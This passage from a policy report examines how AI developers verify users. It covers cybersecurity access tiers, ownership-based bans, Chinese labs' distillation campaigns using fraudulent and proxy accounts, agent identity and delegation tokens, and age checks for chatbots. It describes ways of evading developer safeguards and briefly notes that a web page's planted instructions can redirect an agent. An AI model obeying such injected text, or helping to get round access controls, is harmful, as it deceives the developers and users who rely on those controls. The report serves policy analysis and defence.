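Independent researchers have a different complaint, because Anthropic bars them from Red Team Access however good their record is. A freelance tester who writes exploits can get only Defense Access, and on the benchmark that tier blocked nearly every attack. Anthropic has a plausible reason, since an individual has no employer to run background checks or control their devices. OpenAI has written that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But a company still decides who gets access even if it makes its criteria clear and automates the check, and OpenAI first gave its top level of access to a small set of organisations and researchers it had vetted.

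### What a regulator could reuse

A public agency could copy much of Anthropic's rulebook now. Officials could use the three tiers to write permissions by task, and the list of accepted registers and certificates to decide which organisations' checks to rely on. The caps, expiring keys and separate workspaces restrict an approval to a small group of people more tightly than listing a company's name does. Giving applicants a lower tier while they wait would also suit a public licensing office, which is likely to take longer than two days to decide.

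Regulators would find it difficult to take over other parts of these programmes. Only the developers can set the classifiers and see the requests, and they decide how sensitive the monitoring is. An agency could forbid exploit-writing for unapproved users, but it would depend on Anthropic or OpenAI to turn that rule into a filter, and on their tests to know whether the filter worked. To check those results, it would need its own testers with accounts in each tier. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, since neither their employers nor the company that refused them is well placed to do so.

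As a smaller first step, regulators could require each company to report every quarter how many people applied to each tier, how many it refused, how many of those it accepted on a second attempt and how many members it later removed for misuse. The successful second attempts would give a rough idea of how often the check turns away honest people, and the removals would give a minimum for how many attackers it lets in. Both companies need most of these numbers to run their programmes, and attackers would learn almost nothing from seeing them published.

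## Blocked countries, disguised customers and software agents

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme admits people only after they have proved something about themselves. A country ban admits everyone except those the company recognises as banned, so banned users have a strong reason to hide who they are. US developers have run such bans for years, and in 2026 they accused Chinese AI laboratories of evading them on a huge scale.

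### From blocked countries to blocked owners

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services, and refuse customers elsewhere. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran couldn't buy Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A developer can apply such a list by checking IP addresses, billing countries and phone numbers, which show roughly where an honest customer is.

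Location checks miss subsidiaries. A Chinese company could set up a firm in Singapore and buy access as a Singaporean customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled from blocked jurisdictions, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use its models to build competing ones. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers by ownership, and put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions.

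A server can look up an IP address in milliseconds, but a login doesn't show who owns the customer's company. Banks, which have worked on this problem for much longer, try to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under US rules, a bank that opens an account for a company asks it to name everyone who owns 25% or more, plus one person who runs it. The bank verifies those people's identities, but it may take the company's word that they are the real owners unless it has reason to doubt it. Official registers could provide a way to check, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to the federal one. A developer that wants to know who owns a Delaware company often has little evidence beyond the company's own answer.

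Indirect ownership also needs a rule for counting. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. If Anthropic multiplies the stakes, the Dublin firm passes:

$$0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$$

US sanctions law also has a 50% test, but it would give a different result. Because the Shenzhen company owns most of the holding company, the Treasury would count the holding company's whole 60% stake, and the Dublin firm would fail the test. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, though its reference to "control" suggests the Treasury's. Neither method catches an owner with 49% of the shares and a private contract to appoint the directors.

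Some customers may hide their ownership instead of keeping it below a threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, of using an undisclosed shell company to run a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If the accusation is right, an ownership form would have been useless, because the company hiding its ownership would have filled it in.

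### The copying campaigns

OpenAI and Anthropic made their main accusations within two weeks of each other in February 2026. Both concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They object when a competitor does it with their models, in breach of their terms of service and from a country they don't serve.

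OpenAI was the first to raise the problem, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences. In passages that The News quotes, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked their source, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By its own account, OpenAI had still not stopped the practice a year later, even though it knew whom it was looking for.

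Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach within weeks. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

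Checking accounts one at a time would therefore have found little, so Anthropic compared them with each other. Some of DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods. Across the campaigns, hundreds of accounts sent variations of one harmless-looking prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic then attributed each campaign to a laboratory using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

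Anthropic did not publish the campaigns' start dates, so it is unclear how long it took to notice them. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still had more than 13 million exchanges by the end. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. ThePrint and the Free Press Journal give the September figures for Alibaba and Moonshot.

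| Disclosed | Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not published | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| February | Moonshot | Not published | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| February | MiniMax | Not published | Over 13 million | Included above |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
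| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added. If the June count was complete, more than 120 million of the exchanges in the later count took place after 5 June, and the campaign grew while Anthropic was reporting it to the Senate. Otherwise, the June count missed most of the traffic. The drop in the number of accounts may only mean that Anthropic counted them differently.

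By the summer, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were allegedly passing their own users' live conversations to Claude, instead of writing prompts in bulk, and keeping the answers as training data. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, mostly through accounts that seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. These requests are harder to pick out because real people wrote them. Laboratories also bought saved conversations from resellers, and banning accounts can't stop a buyer who never contacts Anthropic.

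Anthropic has seen no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. This is some evidence that allowing only approved users works better than blocking certain countries. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic can report only what it detected, and a laboratory that needs millions of answers may find public models good enough.

### What the accused companies and the critics said

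DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also publicly rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers.

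Most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which say the practice harms them. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Still, Just Security points out that OpenAI's disclosure corroborates the pattern in Anthropic's. On the Chinese side, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that training on American models' answers had become mainstream industrial practice, with Beijing's encouragement. Those documents are better evidence of copying than of false accounts.

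On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the US companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named six firms, said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and called it the core of those firms' strategy. Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for only about 20 days in total when Moonshot released K3 in July, so either the copying was very fast or it came late in K3's training.

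Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they gained from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's wider AI industry. According to Reuters, distillation is not illegal, can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware objects that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. This weakens their moral complaint but is irrelevant to whether their customer bans worked. By the companies' own figures, the bans failed many times.

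### How Washington responded

In an April memo described by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying that crossed into theft. Either penalty would punish a laboratory only after it had copied a model, and developers would still have to find the accounts it used.

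To help find disguised customers, the agencies' September advisory asked companies to watch for accounts that run day and night without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole business. It also asked model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. That is probably the agencies' best advice, since the laboratories spread requests across providers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also recommended stronger identity verification. Anthropic had already tightened its verification in February for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes that fraudsters used most often.

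The agencies' more troubling advice is to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers, or move them to a weaker model, without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against an opponent who tests every defence, but an honest company with unusual traffic would get the same treatment. It would pay for a good model, receive a poor one and be unable to appeal because it would not know. A regulator could allow the practice only against confirmed copiers, or require developers to record each decision so that an inspector can count the mistakes.

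In November the Commerce Department targeted the laboratories' computing power instead. Its new chip rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Cloud companies will therefore have to trace ownership through shell companies, a difficult task that Anthropic took on voluntarily.

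### The customer's customer

Even if Anthropic correctly verified every direct customer and let no false accounts through, it might still not know who was using Claude, because many customers pass on requests for other people.

Its September report describes one account that had served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a laboratory associated with a state, to fund research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. All of them appeared on Anthropic's servers as one customer. In another case, criminals stole an AI API key from a company's software vendors and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the key's owner would have found a legitimate business.

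People who used Kimi or DeepSeek, some of them through routing services popular in Europe and the United States, in turn did not know that their words were going to Anthropic. The relayed conversations included names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. None of these people could have proved their eligibility to Anthropic, because they did not know they were its users.

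Information gets lost even in an ordinary chain of honest businesses. Suppose an accounting-software company in Dublin buys Claude through a cloud marketplace and builds a bookkeeping assistant. A furniture importer in Lisbon subscribes to the assistant. The importer's bookkeeper has an agent match invoices to payments overnight, and the agent calls the assistant hundreds of times. Suppose also that a company in Guangzhou owns 70% of the importer, and that a rule forbids service to end users with such owners.

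| Link | What it knows | What it would have to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The cloud account and whatever the contract lets it see of the requests | Nothing, because it makes the decision |
| Cloud marketplace | The software company's legal name and payment details | Its own check of the software company, and the statements it receives from below |
| App company | The importer's name and card, and the bookkeeper's email address | Which customer and which user each request belongs to |
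| End user (the bookkeeper and her employer) | Who she is and who owns the importer | Proof of ownership, and confirmation that she works there |
| Agent | Its instructions and the keys it holds | For whom it acts, on what task and until when |

Only the importer is certain to know about the owner in Guangzhou, but it would lose the service if it disclosed this, and each company further up the chain would lose a sale by asking. The app company also has a good commercial reason to hide its customer list from Anthropic, which sells its own products to small businesses. So besides a new field in each request, the rule needs someone without a stake in the sale to certify the facts, and a way for the app company to pass them on without revealing its customers' names.

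Anthropic avoids much of this in cybersecurity by refusing products that let customers write their own prompts. The same rule would not work for a bookkeeping assistant, because its users need to ask whatever questions come up.

### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems should carry identifiers. In the Lisbon example, each running copy of the agent would have its own number. Anyone who received a request from it could use the number to look up its operator, the underlying model and perhaps a record of past incidents. If one copy misbehaved, the developer could block its number without cutting off the whole accounting firm.

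The identifier is useful only if a stranger can't copy it. The operator therefore signs each request with a secret cryptographic key. The recipient checks the signature against a matching public key, which anyone can see but can't use to produce signatures.

Some systems for identifying software agents are in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a digital signature when it visits a website, and Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, checks the signatures. Microsoft offers companies a directory that gives each of their agents its own identity, as it does for employees. But a shop can use the ChatGPT agent's signature only to confirm that OpenAI runs the agent, not to identify the person who sent it.

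The scheme is also voluntary. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the identifier out, so the identifier helps only where recipients turn away unmarked agents, and websites that want visitors may let them in. An operator can also give a thousand customers' tasks the same number, which would recreate the reseller problem. A permanent number lets websites track a person's agent across the internet, so a sensible design would show each recipient a different number and let only the operator link them.

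### Signed records of who authorised what

Authenticated delegation adds the missing person. Tobin South and colleagues set out a version in 2025 that extends the login standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It uses three signed records, called tokens:

- A user token comes from an identity provider, such as the bookkeeper's employer, and identifies her.
- An agent token identifies the software and its operator.
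- A delegation token links the two. It might state that this agent may read invoices and ask the accounting assistant about them until 6 am, but may not make payments.

The agent presents the tokens with its request. The app company checks the signatures and expiry time, and whether the request is within the limits. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, it passes on a narrower permission, and the record shows both steps. An investigator could later trace a harmful request back to the person who originally authorized the agent.

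Much of the technology for tracing a software agent's request back to the end user already exists. Companies routinely use OAuth, the underlying standard, to let one program act on a person's account in another, and a 2020 extension can record a chain of programs acting for each other. In September 2025 Google announced a payment protocol in which a shopper signs a mandate that limits what an agent may buy. But no major developer appears to require an unbroken record leading back to the end user before its model answers a request.

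A delegation record proves that an account gave permission, but not that the account holder told the truth about who she is. A shell company can sign valid tokens for a hidden owner. The record also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has. A malicious web page may contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its owner's, and if the resulting action is within the permission, every signature will still be valid. Software can easily enforce a limit such as "read invoices", but "use the model only for defensive work" is harder to enforce because someone has to interpret each request. Permission can also be hard to withdraw. A token that lasts all night stays valid when the bookkeeper resigns at midnight, unless every recipient keeps checking a list of cancelled tokens. Tokens that last only minutes are safer but need constant renewal.

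### Credentials that reveal one attribute

The app company's worry about its customer list calls for a different tool. A selective-disclosure credential lets its holder prove one fact and keep the others hidden. In one common design, the issuer combines each fact $v_i$ with a random number $r_i$ and runs the pair through a hash function $H$, which produces a short code that nobody can practicably reverse:

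$$h_i = H(r_i, v_i)$$

The issuer signs the list of codes $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and gives the holder the facts and the random numbers. Suppose another importer, with only Portuguese owners, held such a credential listing its name, address, registration number and a line reading "majority-owned from a blocked country: no". To prove its ownership status, it would reveal only that line and the random number for it. The developer would recompute the code, find it in the signed list and learn nothing else. Without the random numbers, anyone with the list could discover a hidden yes-or-no answer by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which matched.

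People can already use such credentials. Several US states issue digital driving licences that let the holder share selected details, and EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. For companies, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation runs a register of more than two million organisations, many of which report their parent companies. The foundation also issues a digitally signed version of the identifier. A developer could probably build an ownership credential fastest on that register.

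In the basic design, if a company shows the same signed list to two recipients, they can compare records and recognise it. To prevent this, the issuer can hand out many single-use copies, or the holder can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without displaying the signed list. But the more anonymous the credential, the harder it is to notice that hundreds of customers are borrowing the same one. One compromise is a code that stays the same for each recipient but differs between recipients, so that Anthropic could count how often a credential appears and cap its use without learning whose it is.

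Cryptography also can't ensure that the issuer's statement is true. Companies report their own parent companies to the register, and the register allows them to withhold a parent for certain reasons. The staff who check the reports rely largely on documents the company supplies. Ownership changes, so a credential issued in January may be wrong by March. A laboratory that set up an undisclosed shell company could get it a genuine credential, unless the issuer investigated owners far more closely than banks are now required to.

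## Age limits on chatbots and companion apps

Age is one of the easiest user classes to certify, because nearly everyone has an official date of birth and can get a document that shows it. Company ownership is harder to certify because a company can keep its real owner out of a register. Legislators in several places have already required companies to check users' ages.

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths pushed chatbot companies to act. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't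 human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. These duties depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks about age may avoid them.

### Documents, faces and behaviour

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie. The software compares it with the photo on the document, and another test looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. The checking service then sends the chatbot company either the date of birth or just "over 18".

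A genuine identity document is as reliable for someone just under 18 as for someone much older, so document checks don't produce more errors near the age limit. They fail when the document is forged or borrowed, and they exclude people who have none. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), part of a trial funded by the Australian government, notes that younger people, recent migrants and First Nations people are less likely to hold official identity documents.

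Face estimation doesn't require people to show a document or identify themselves. A camera takes a picture, a model trained on faces of known ages estimates how old the person looks, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. A well-designed service then deletes the picture.

The US standards institute NIST tests these models on millions of government photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, last updated in August 2025) gives the share of teenagers whom each model wrongly estimated to be 25 or older. The figures below are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth, based on photographs taken in immigration offices.

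| True age | Idemia (idemia-002) | Yoti (yoti-003) | Hangzhuo AIlu (hzailu-001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52.2% |

A law that required only "facial age estimation" would allow all three models, even though the worst lets through about 27 times as many 17-year-olds as the best. Error rates also differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. One model from the company Innovatrics judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, but only 2% of boys the same age from that region. Results are worse with webcam pictures from border crossings, which are probably closer to the pictures a teenager would take on a phone in poor light.

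Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the company Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongly passing people at the 25 threshold in the May 2026 update, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. The article doesn't give the ages that rate covers, so it can't be compared with the table. The article also reports that the newest models have lower average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups.

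Australia's trial tested face checks, mostly on school pupils, with the threshold set at the age limit. The results show why no face check should use that threshold.

| True age | Limit of 13 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 62.9% wrongly let in | 25.2% wrongly let in (all under 13) |
| 13 | 23.6% wrongly refused | 38.3% wrongly let in |
| 14 | 10.3% wrongly refused | 59.4% wrongly let in |
| 15 | 6.0% wrongly refused | 73.3% wrongly let in |
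| 16 | 1.3% wrongly refused | 13.9% wrongly refused |
| 17 | 1.3% wrongly refused | 8.7% wrongly refused |

The results for the limit of 16 already exclude two providers whose systems did badly throughout. The refusal rates at 16 and 17 are uncertain because the trial's text gives lower figures than its table. A typical error of about three years is enough for most 15-year-olds to be judged 16 or older.

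The third method predicts age from records or behaviour. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (2025) divides it into three steps: find a fact about a person, check that it belongs to the user, and draw a conclusion about the user's age. For example, someone on the Australian electoral roll is probably over 18, and a pupil in Year 9 is probably between 13 and 15. A model can also predict from slang that a user is probably under 12, but with low confidence.

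Neither evaluation gives error rates by age for age prediction. NIST tests only faces, and the Australian trial assessed prediction by reading providers' documents and interviewing them, recording accuracy "as claimed". The trial's finding that prediction systems are viable is therefore much weaker evidence than its face tests.

### Asking for proof from anyone who looks under 25

Shops that sell alcohol often ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age is lower. Online services can do the same when they estimate age from a person's face. The buffer is the gap between the legal age and the estimated age at which a person passes without further proof. People whose estimated age falls within the buffer can still get access if they prove their age another way, usually with a document.

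Hanaoka and colleagues' figures for Idemia's model show that a wider buffer above the age limit lets fewer minors through but requires more adults to prove their age. If a service with a limit of 18 admits everyone who appears to be 22 or older, 1.5% of minors get through and 8.5% of adults have to provide proof. Raising the threshold to 25 changes these shares to 0.3% and 14%.

$$\text{bar at 22: } 1{,}000 \times 0.015 = 15 \text{ minors pass}, \qquad 9{,}000 \times 0.085 = 765 \text{ adults asked}$$

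$$\text{bar at 25: } 1{,}000 \times 0.003 = 3 \text{ minors pass}, \qquad 9{,}000 \times 0.14 = 1{,}260 \text{ adults asked}$$

The higher bar stops 12 more minors and makes 495 more adults find a document, or about 41 adults for each minor. The ratio would probably be worse for a chatbot company, because NIST gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and a service popular with students has far more adults who look under 25.

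A buffer also works less well for younger limits. The trial suggests that a service for people aged 16 and over should pass only those who appear to be about 19 or older, to keep 15-year-olds out. Most of the 16- and 17-year-olds it is supposed to admit would then need a document, and that age group is the least likely to have one.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI do

In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users from their behaviour. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts*, the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. If it classifies an account as probably a minor's, OpenAI restricts material such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual or romantic role play. Android Authority reports that accounts also get the under-18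 version when the prediction is inconclusive.

An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by submitting a selfie or identity document to Persona, which also checks documents for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

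This sequence is sensible because most adults never have to show anything, and those who do can correct the mistake themselves. But if a chatbot had 500 million adult users and its model misjudged 2% of them (both figures are invented), ten million people would have to choose between a restricted service and a face or document check. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. These complaints are evidence that errors happen, but they don't measure how often, and teenagers whom the model mistakes for adults have no reason to complain.

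To estimate how often it mistakes minors for adults, OpenAI could ask a random sample of users it has classed as adults to verify their age, with an outside auditor watching. It could also publish how many people appeal being classed as minors and how many of them turn out to be adults.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, after a few weeks of shrinking daily time limits. It still offers them other features, such as interactive stories. To check ages, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside services. An adult mistaken for a minor loses more on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, because open-ended conversation is most of what the app is for. Minors also have a stronger motive to get past the check for the same reason.

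### California's shared age signal

Each of these companies had to build or buy its own check. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, moves the question to the device, which asks it once on behalf of every app. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It works in four steps:

1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks the account holder for the age or birth date of the person who will use it. For a child, the account holder is supposed to be a parent or guardian.
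2. The operating system places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the bracket.
4. The operating system or app store sends the bracket through an API, without any more personal information than the law requires.

From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even when the user reaches the service by another route. The developer must rely on the signal unless it has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different. This fills the gap in SB 243, since a developer whose companion app receives a "13 to 15" signal can't claim it didn't know the user was a child.

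The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. Companies that make a good-faith effort to provide the signal aren't liable if it is wrong. Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before 2027.

The act doesn't require anyone to check what the account holder enters. A 15-year-old who sets up his own phone can claim to be 30, and every app will receive the same false answer. When a family enters the child's real age, the child can't give a false one to individual apps, so the design is less accurate mainly where parents aren't involved. It also avoids collecting documents from tens of millions of adults.

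When Newsom signed the act, he asked legislators to address accounts that a family shares and profiles that one person uses on several devices. As signed, the act also defines operating system providers broadly enough to include volunteers who maintain free versions of Linux and may have no user accounts to attach an age to. Someone who uses a chatbot only in a browser may never send an age signal, because the duty begins when someone downloads an app.

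Even an age bracket can reveal a user's birthday, because a developer that receives "13 to 15" on Monday and "16 or 17" on Tuesday knows the user has just turned 16. The operating system could hide this by updating users' brackets only at fixed times of the year, but some teenagers would then stay in the younger bracket for months after their birthday.

### Texas and Utah

Texas and Utah have also made app stores responsible for checking users' ages, but they require stronger proof and give parents a veto.

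| | California AB 1043 | Texas SB 2420 | Utah SB 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes age | Operating system, from what the account holder enters | App store, by a commercially reasonable method | App store, by commercially available methods |
| Parental consent | Not required | Required for each download or purchase by a minor | Required for minors' downloads and purchases |
| What the app receives | Age bracket | Age category and consent status | Age category and consent status |
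| Main duties due, as enacted | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 6 May 2026 |

Utah passed its law first, in March 2025, but a judge ruled on the Texas law sooner. Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect, after a technology trade association and a group of students sued. He compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before letting a child in. Texas appealed. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Utah, but Utah's law also requires age checks for everybody and parental consent for almost any app, the two features that troubled him.

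AB 1043 is probably easier to defend because adults in California can download anything after entering a birth date, and the act doesn't require minors to get anyone's permission. Google and Meta had disagreed over whether app stores or apps should be responsible for checking ages, but both supported the act.

### Chatbots under Australian, British and Chinese rules

Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages before showing it. These codes are separate from the country's minimum age of 16 for social media, which does not in itself apply to chatbots.

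Britain's Online Safety Act was written for websites where users see each other's content, and it covers only some chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if, for example, users can share its output with other users, it searches several websites, or it generates pornography. A private conversation with a companion character could meet none of these conditions.

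China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that providers of human-like AI services should identify users who are probably minors, move them to a special mode and offer a way to appeal. This is close to what OpenAI does with ChatGPT, except that the state would require it.

### Getting around the checks

Britain's duties on pornography and other harmful material took effect on 25 July 2025, and many people immediately turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. Proton, a VPN provider, reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. Ofcom later estimated that about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps before the change, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. The figures don't separate children from adults who didn't want to show their faces to a pornography site.

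The checks did have an effect. Pornhub's owner, which opposes the rules, said in October that its British traffic had fallen by 77%. Some of the missing visitors were using VPNs or had moved to sites that ignored the law. But the number of VPN users soon fell back, which probably would not have happened if all the missing visitors had been using VPNs to reach the same site. The checks seem to deter casual visitors more than determined ones, and a teenager attached to a companion character may well be determined.

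A VPN defeats a rule that depends on location, but it doesn't remove an age that the device reports, which is an advantage of California's approach. Users can also trick face checks. In July 2025, users of the chat service Discord got past one by pointing the camera at a realistic video-game character. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, observes that a working service usually needs separate software to detect such tricks, which NIST's error rates don't include.

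### Stolen identity documents

Discord also had the breach most relevant to chatbots. In October 2025 it disclosed that attackers who had got into a customer-service contractor's systems might have seen identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A service that deletes every selfie within seconds can still accumulate identity documents through appeals.

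Three months earlier, attackers had copied about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. Around 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Users can't change their faces after a breach the way they can change a password, and replacing a passport number takes time and money.

OpenAI's arrangement with Persona limits the damage, since the documents stay out of OpenAI's systems and Persona keeps them for a week at most. But it also concentrates them at one company that works for many others. A regulator could set a maximum storage time and have inspectors check for files kept past that limit, including those held by contractors who handle appeals. Biometric Update reports that Australia's trial, however, found some providers building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how people had verified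 their age. The trial warned that this could lead companies to collect and keep too much data.

### Objections to checking everyone's age

Civil-liberties groups object that services can't identify children without checking adults' ages too. An adult may decide not to ask a chatbot about abortion, debt or an illness if the account is linked to a passport. Credentials that prove only that a user is old enough would help, as would devices that share only an age bracket, because the chatbot company would learn less than it would from an identity document. The user would still have to trust the credential issuer or device maker not to record which services request the information.

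In the United States, the legal argument depends on what the age check restricts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. It reasoned that the state may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults was incidental. But most of what people discuss with a chatbot is lawful for minors to read. A rule limiting only sexual role play is closer to the pornography case, while one barring minors from the whole product is closer to Pitman's bookshop.

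Critics also doubt that the checks treat people equally. The Australian trial found average errors of 2.55 years for the lightest skin tones and 3.01 for the darkest, and judged the difference acceptable under a rule of thumb that allows a 20% disparity. A Guardian analysis of the trial's data found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings can be correct, because skin tone is a poor substitute for ethnicity. The trial also reported that its samples of some groups were too small. Average error in years is the wrong measure in any case, because families care how often the system mistakes their 15-year-old for an adult.

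The Free Speech Union of Australia criticises the trial itself, noting that the trial team appointed its only peer reviewer and that some members resigned in protest. The group campaigns against these rules, but its criticism is fair where the trial relied on providers' claims. The criticism is weaker for the face tests, because a team trying to please the industry probably wouldn't have reported such poor results at the age limits of 13 and 16.

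### From age to profession

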